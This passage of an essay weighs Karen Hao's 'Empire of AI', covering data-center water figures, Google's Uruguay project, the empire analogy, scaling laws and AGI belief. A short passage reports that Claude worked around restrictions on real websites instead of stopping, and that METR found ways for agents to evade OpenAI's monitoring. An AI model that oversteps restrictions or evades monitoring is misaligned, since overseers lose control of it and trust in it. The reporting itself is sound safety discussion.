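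Masley quotes the paper's two projections for 2027. Water withdrawal, meaning all the water taken from a source, would be 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters. Water consumption, the part that does not return to the source, would be 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic meters. Hao gave the withdrawal range, in gallons, as the figure for consumption, and so overstated consumption about elevenfold.

The gap is so wide because most of the withdrawal happens at power plants, which can take cooling water from a river and return most of it. In a data center, some of the cooling water evaporates and is lost to the local supply, at least for a time. Withdrawal can still matter where a river is low, but consumption is usually the better guide to whether a community will run short of water.

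The original paragraph also discussed drinking water just before it gave the total, so readers could easily assume that all of it was drinkable. Masley calculates that only about 3 percent would be drinking water used in data centers. He also says that about 15 percent of AI's water consumption in the United States takes place on site, which would put the share nearer 1 percent.

Hao replaced "consume" with "use," described the water as "predominantly" fresh and explained that some of it goes to generating electricity. She now compares the total with the water withdrawn in the UK. This fixes the error, although "use" is still ambiguous to readers who don't know the difference between withdrawing water and consuming it. Masley praised her for the changes. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks a data center's footprint should not include power plants'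 water at all, because people rarely count it for other industries.

Masley also complains that the book gives American readers too little sense of scale. He cites an estimate that data centers in Arizona's Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, would use 905 million gallons in 2025, about 0.12 percent of the county's water. Golf courses there use about 29 billion gallons. Hao describes the state's water crisis without giving a figure for data centers, so this criticism is fair. It is less fair to her passage on Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-4, because she reports that Microsoft's data centers consumed 11.5 million gallons in one month, 6 percent of the district's water.

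In comments to WIRED, You said that data centers' water use was not a nationwide crisis in the near term, but would be "a big problem" in places already short of water. That supports Hao's decision to report from particular communities, but it also means she needed accurate local figures.

### Uruguay: a lawsuit over a secret number

In Uruguay, Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher, regularly checked the environment ministry's website for large industrial projects. There he found Google's plan for a data center near Montevideo, with the water figures marked confidential. He had successfully requested public information about twenty times before, but the ministry at first refused this request, saying the figures were proprietary. Pena sued, relying on the clause about water in Uruguay's constitution, with a lawyer friend working for free.

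Four months later, in March 2023, Pena won. The ministry then disclosed that Google planned for the data center to take two million gallons a day from the drinking water supply, equal to the daily use of 55,000 people. Soon after, drought left much of Montevideo with salty tap water, and thousands of people protested against Google and other industries. In late 2023, Google switched the design to a cooling system that uses no water and said it would cut the facility to a third of its size.

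Montevideo's system supplies about 500,000 cubic meters, or 132 million gallons, a day. Two million gallons would have been 1.5 percent of that. Masley suspects that this figure was also an upper limit, and if the data center used 20 percent of it, its share would be 0.3 percent. Hao gives no such comparison. Google had not yet built the data center in 2023, so it cannot have contributed to that year's shortage. Hao blames the crisis on climate change and on the state's allocation of water, more than 80 percent of which goes to industry, mainly export farming. Masley replies that most countries divide their water similarly.

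These small percentages don't resolve Pena's complaint that the public could not find out the number. In a similar fight in Oregon in 2022, a city spent months in court trying to keep Google's water use from the newspaper *The Oregonian*, calling it a trade secret. Google later began to publish its data centers' water use. Without such disclosures, neither Hao nor her critics could say how much water a data center takes.

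Google went ahead in Uruguay with the new design. The company put its investment at more than $850 million in López's *A new data center in Latin America*. According to MercoPress' *Foundation stone laid for Google's data center in Uruguay* (2024), officials laid the foundation stone in August 2024 and expected the site to be ready in 26 months, which would have been around October 2026. Google still described the site as in development on its *Canelones, Uruguay* page in June 2026, but had dropped that label from its list of locations by October. InfoNegocios' *Orsi, el presidente de los data centers* (2026) counts it among the large facilities installed in the country. The site may therefore be finished, though Google does not appear to have announced an opening.

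The Spanish company Solaria plans to spend $5.7 billion on data centers and solar power in Uruguay, and the country's industry minister says the project will be five times the size of Google's. At a university event in September 2026, academics, human rights experts and activists called for more information about such projects and more public participation in decisions about them, as la diaria's *“¿Quién paga los costos?” y “hay muy poca información”* (2026) reported.

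## The argument that AI companies are empires

Hao's cases from Kenya, Chile and Uruguay could be separate stories, one about a badly paid job and two about planning disputes. She thinks they have a common cause. Her argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI chose to improve AI by scaling it, although other methods existed.
2. Scaling at this size requires data, labor, land, energy and water, which the companies take from people with little power to refuse.
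3. The promise of AGI justifies the taking, both to the public and to the companies' own staff.
4. The companies employ or fund most AI researchers, which keeps rivals and critics weak and makes scaling look inevitable.

### The parallels with older empires

Empires "lay claim to resources that are not their own," Hao told The Diplomat (2025), and she thinks AI companies do the same with writing, art and personal data. In an interview with Jessica Washington (2026) of The Intercept, she gave the example of people who posted photographs on Flickr without imagining that anyone would train an image generator on the pictures. Empires also grew rich on labor they barely paid for, and she sees AI companies' use of data workers the same way. Empires controlled what people could know, and she says AI companies do this by employing or funding most of the field's researchers. Empires also claimed that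 they had a civilizing mission and that an evil rival threatened it. In Hao's account, OpenAI first cast Google as that rival, and Silicon Valley now casts China in the role.

Hao used to call the AI industry as a whole an empire. In the book she treats each company as its own empire because, as she told Hendrix, empires justified themselves partly by claiming to be morally better than other empires.

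Hao is inconsistent about how literally she means the comparison. She described empire to Washington as a "metaphor," but she told Bianet, a Turkish news site, that the companies' behavior "directly parallels that of historical empires" and that they "literally grab a lot of land." Taking people's data without asking is a literal parallel, but buying a site for a data center is not, because colonial powers seized territory and then governed the people on it.

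Hao compares AI companies most closely to the British East India Company, which turned economic leverage in India into political control and eventually ruled much of the subcontinent. She told Hendrix that we are "literally seeing this play out again," with AI companies and the American government using each other to expand. She also sees a difference in speed, since the British Empire moved at the pace of ships, while an AI company can make dozens of decisions in an hour that affect billions of people.

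### Where the argument comes from

Hao told Lounge, an Indian magazine, that two works had influenced her most. *The Costs of Connection* (2019), by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, argues that companies now appropriate human life as data, much as colonizers appropriated land, an idea known as data colonialism. The other was *Decolonial AI*, a 2020 paper from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) had already described AI as an extractive industry, tracing it back to mines, warehouses and low-paid workers. Hao adds the history of the decisions inside OpenAI that increased the demand for data, materials and labor.

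Hao's case against scaling draws on *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from more text than anyone can inspect, and produce fluent sentences without understanding them. Google told Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees, and she lost her job in the dispute.

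That episode is good evidence for the fourth step of Hao's argument. But she overstates the point when she tells Washington that "any research that reveals inconvenient truths is actively censored," since DeepMind published one of the two works that gave her the empire thesis. Cost may control research more than censorship does, because universities can't afford to train the largest models. For this reason, OpenAI itself suggested in 2019 that governments consider giving academic researchers more money.

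### "OpenAI's Law" and the scaling law

That suggestion appears in an addendum to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis of how much compute the best-known AI systems had used. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a roughly tenfold rise each year. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years. Hao calls the faster trend "OpenAI's Law." In her account, OpenAI's leaders believed they had to keep up with it to stay ahead. Researchers with a larger sample later estimated the doubling time at about six months.

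The trend shows how much compute laboratories chose to use, but it can't show that they needed that much. OpenAI also listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. That work used nearly 900 times less compute than one large translation system of the period. This supports Hao's claim in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI* that better algorithms were an alternative to scale. But the transformer became so important largely because it worked well at much larger sizes.

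A scaling law, by contrast, predicts what additional size, data or compute will buy. The two are easy to confuse, because Hao sometimes calls the scaling laws "OpenAI's Laws," according to Andrew Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a number that falls as a model gives higher probability to the word that actually comes next. When data was plentiful, they found:

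L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Loss is proportional to N^−0.076, so doubling N lowers the loss by about 5 percent, whatever the starting size. For a model that typically gives the right word a 1 in 20 chance, doubling N raises that chance to about 1 in 17. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. The exponent for compute is only 0.050, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

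These returns were steady enough to plan around, even though they look poor. Kaplan and colleagues found that the trend held across more than six orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. They also found that changing a model's shape made only a few percent difference, so size, data and compute were the obvious things to spend money on. A small fall in average loss can also matter a great deal in use, because most words are easy to guess and much of the remaining error is in the hard ones, such as the next step of a calculation. A company that stops paying for these gains also risks losing customers to one that continues.

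Kaplan and colleagues expected the gains from scaling to flatten eventually, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local fits to data instead of universal theorems.

Companies have also changed how they scale. The 2020 paper recommended spending most of any additional compute on larger models, with about five times the data for every eightfold increase in size. By 2022 other researchers had found that large models needed far more text than this. This finding strengthens Hao's second step, because it made data even more valuable. More recently, companies have put compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes, and into letting models work longer on each problem. Spending has kept rising. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according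 to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Is belief in AGI a religion?

In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao calls the pursuit of AGI "a faith-based idea." TechCrunch, presenting her argument, compares AGI's role to that of Christianity in European colonialism and quotes her on interviewing people "whose voices were shaking from the fervor of their beliefs." Her book divides the believers into "boomers," who want to speed AI up, and "doomers," who fear it could destroy humanity. She thinks they share the same faith. Both groups expect AGI to decide humanity's future, and either view can persuade people that the right company must build it first. Hao accepts that many believers are sincere, but she can't tell whether Altman is.

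Hao's best argument is that AGI has no fixed definition. Scientists don't agree on what intelligence is, and OpenAI describes AGI differently to different audiences. She told Washington that Altman offers consumers a wonderful assistant and Congress a cure for cancer, while the company's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by the money it could generate. She also cites a 2025 survey in which about 75 percent of AI researchers did not think the field was on the path to AGI.

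But researchers can measure what AI does without agreeing on what intelligence is. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. The same month brought AI-assisted proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof of that conjecture and understood it.

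These results don't establish that AI will soon outperform people at most economically valuable work, much of which has no answer that a computer can check. But the people who expected more compute to keep producing new abilities made a testable prediction, and it has held up well. The survey Hao cites predates most of this evidence.

Safety researchers have evidence for their fears too. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, from the same month, described several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. Neither report shows that AI will kill everyone, but both give reasons for worry that don't depend on faith.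 Hao told *Scientific American* that she doesn't believe AI will develop agency of its own, but even if she is right, software that gets around its restrictions can do serious damage.

The idea of a single creed also fits the companies better than their critics. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Hao said that fear of a rogue AI, or of one in the wrong hands, lets companies claim they need "supreme control" over the technology. This is a fair criticism of a laboratory that warns about AGI while racing to build it, but it doesn't apply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an international halt. Such a halt would stop much of the expansion that Hao opposes.

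She is more persuasive about how companies use these fears. In her account of Altman's Senate testimony, his talk of existential risk and China drew attention away from labor and natural resources, as technical writer Tom Johnson recalls in *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* on I'd Rather Be Writing. Benjamin Wallace-Wells of *The New Yorker*, quoted on Hao's page for the book, agrees that the public should think less about AI's supposed sentience and more about its effects on workers and the environment.

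### Who pays for what scaling produced

Hao often treats whether scaling produced new abilities and who is harmed by it as a single question. She told Washington that the industry's huge infrastructure is "not technically necessary." This is true if the goal is to transcribe speech or predict the shape of a protein, but every general model that writes software and proves difficult theorems has been built with an enormous amount of compute. However impressive a model's abilities are, though, they don't address Okinyi's complaints about his work in Nairobi.

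Some of the harms also depend on scale much more than others. A large model needs electricity and land for its servers, but it doesn't always need water. Google switched its designs for Cerrillos and Uruguay to cooling systems that use none. A large model also needs a lot of text, though companies could have asked permission to use more of it or paid for it. It doesn't need low wages. A company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute could pay data workers several times as much with little effect on its plans. The word "requires" in Hao's second step is therefore wrong about labor, but this makes the companies look worse, because they could have scaled without treating workers this way.

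Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between the camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They propose reforming institutions and making society more resilient. Someone who agrees with them can accept METR's figures without expecting salvation or extinction, and still ask who should control the technology and who should pay for it.

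### Objections to the analogy

On I'd Rather Be Writing, Johnson finds some truth in the analogy but says Hao draws it only in "broad strokes." He writes that AI companies don't enforce their control with armies and have to obey the law. The best reply is that the East India Company also started out as a trader, and that a contract means little when one side is desperate for work. But that company raised its own army and, from 1765, collected taxes in Bengal. In Chile, residents challenged Google's permit in court, and Google eventually gave it up. Colonial subjects could rarely bring such a challenge, although it took the residents years of volunteer work.

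Another objection is that users and host countries gain from AI. Millions of people use ChatGPT because they find it helpful, and Uruguay wanted Google's investment. Hao can reply that people can gain from a bargain that is unfair or that they never agreed to. The railways that Britain built in India were useful too. But she overstates her case when she tells Scientific American that data workers "see absolutely none of the economic value" they create. They receive wages, and her real complaint is that the wages are too low and the work too unreliable. One worker, Winnie, had been waiting months for a task when Hao spoke to her. When tasks did arrive, she would work for 22 hours straight to feed her children. Johnson reasonably asks how typical such stories are.

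Cheap labor and heavy use of resources are also common in other industries, such as clothing and mining. Hao responds that colonialism is "the fusion of capital and ideology," and that for AI companies, that ideology is AGI. For example, she recalled to Hendrix that OpenAI defended the work in Kenya as necessary to its mission of benefiting humanity, a defense few clothing companies would make of a factory.

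Deck notes, however, that Hao spends little time on earlier technology companies, which also announced lofty missions, such as "connecting the world," and pursued growth in every country they could reach. Sama had moderated content for Facebook before it worked for OpenAI. Deck still considers OpenAI's way of scaling, and the harm it does, distinct. Facebook grew by adding users, whereas OpenAI's models grew by adding data and compute. This difference explains the new data centers but not the working conditions in Nairobi, which already existed in the industry.

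Ftrain's *AI's Hot, Hot Mess* describes the companies in the book as "sort of like monopolies, but worse." Much of Hao's evidence concerns concentrated economic power, which competition, labor and environmental law already have tools to address. Unlike "monopoly," the word "empire" also covers the mission and the gap in wealth between the countries that own the models and those that supply the labor. But the term is much less useful for predicting what will happen. Tibor Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*, shares Hao's concern about the direction of AI but calls its future form "anything but certain."

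### Smaller models, consent and fair pay

Hao compares the term "AI" to "transportation", which covers both bicycles and rockets. She told Washington that companies advertise the benefits of bicycles while building rockets, and that society should build more bicycles. By bicycles she means small models for particular tasks, made with the consent of the people whose data they use and with fair pay for data workers.

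Her favorite example is Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit radio broadcaster in New Zealand that has broadcast in Māori for decades. It wanted to open its archive to learners so they could hear older speakers whose language was less changed by colonization. Few people had both the skill and the time to transcribe the recordings, so Te Hiku built a speech recognition tool. According to Hao's account for the AI Now Institute, it consulted the community throughout and promised never to give the data to large technology companies. She also praises Masakhane, which works on African languages, and Climate Change AI, which documents uses such as balancing power grids and reducing the energy buildings need.

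Models like these can't do what large general models now do. A speech recognition tool can transcribe an archive, but it can't write software or prove a theorem. Someone has to choose its task and gather suitable examples in advance, whereas people can give a general model a problem that its makers never considered. So Hao was wrong to tell Washington that society can have "the benefits of AI without any of the costs" by changing the kind of system it builds. Science News, which liked the book, still called her plan for change "a little rudimentary." Johnson points out that OpenAI began with altruistic aims too, and says Hao doesn't explain how smaller projects would avoid the same need for money.

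Hao's best evidence that a specialized system can be very valuable is AlphaFold, a model she often cites that predicts protein structures. Its makers trained it on relatively few chips and won a Nobel Prize. But they worked at Google DeepMind and had the resources of a company she calls an empire.

Her alternatives are more convincing for people who don't need a general model. A broadcaster that wants to transcribe its archive doesn't need a system that can prove theorems, and a small country may get more from a few specialized tools than from trying to copy OpenAI. Fair pay is possible with models of any size, so the largest companies could adopt it now. They would find it much harder to get consent. Te Hiku could ask a community it had served for decades, but the maker of a general model would have to ask millions of strangers whose writing it had collected from the internet.
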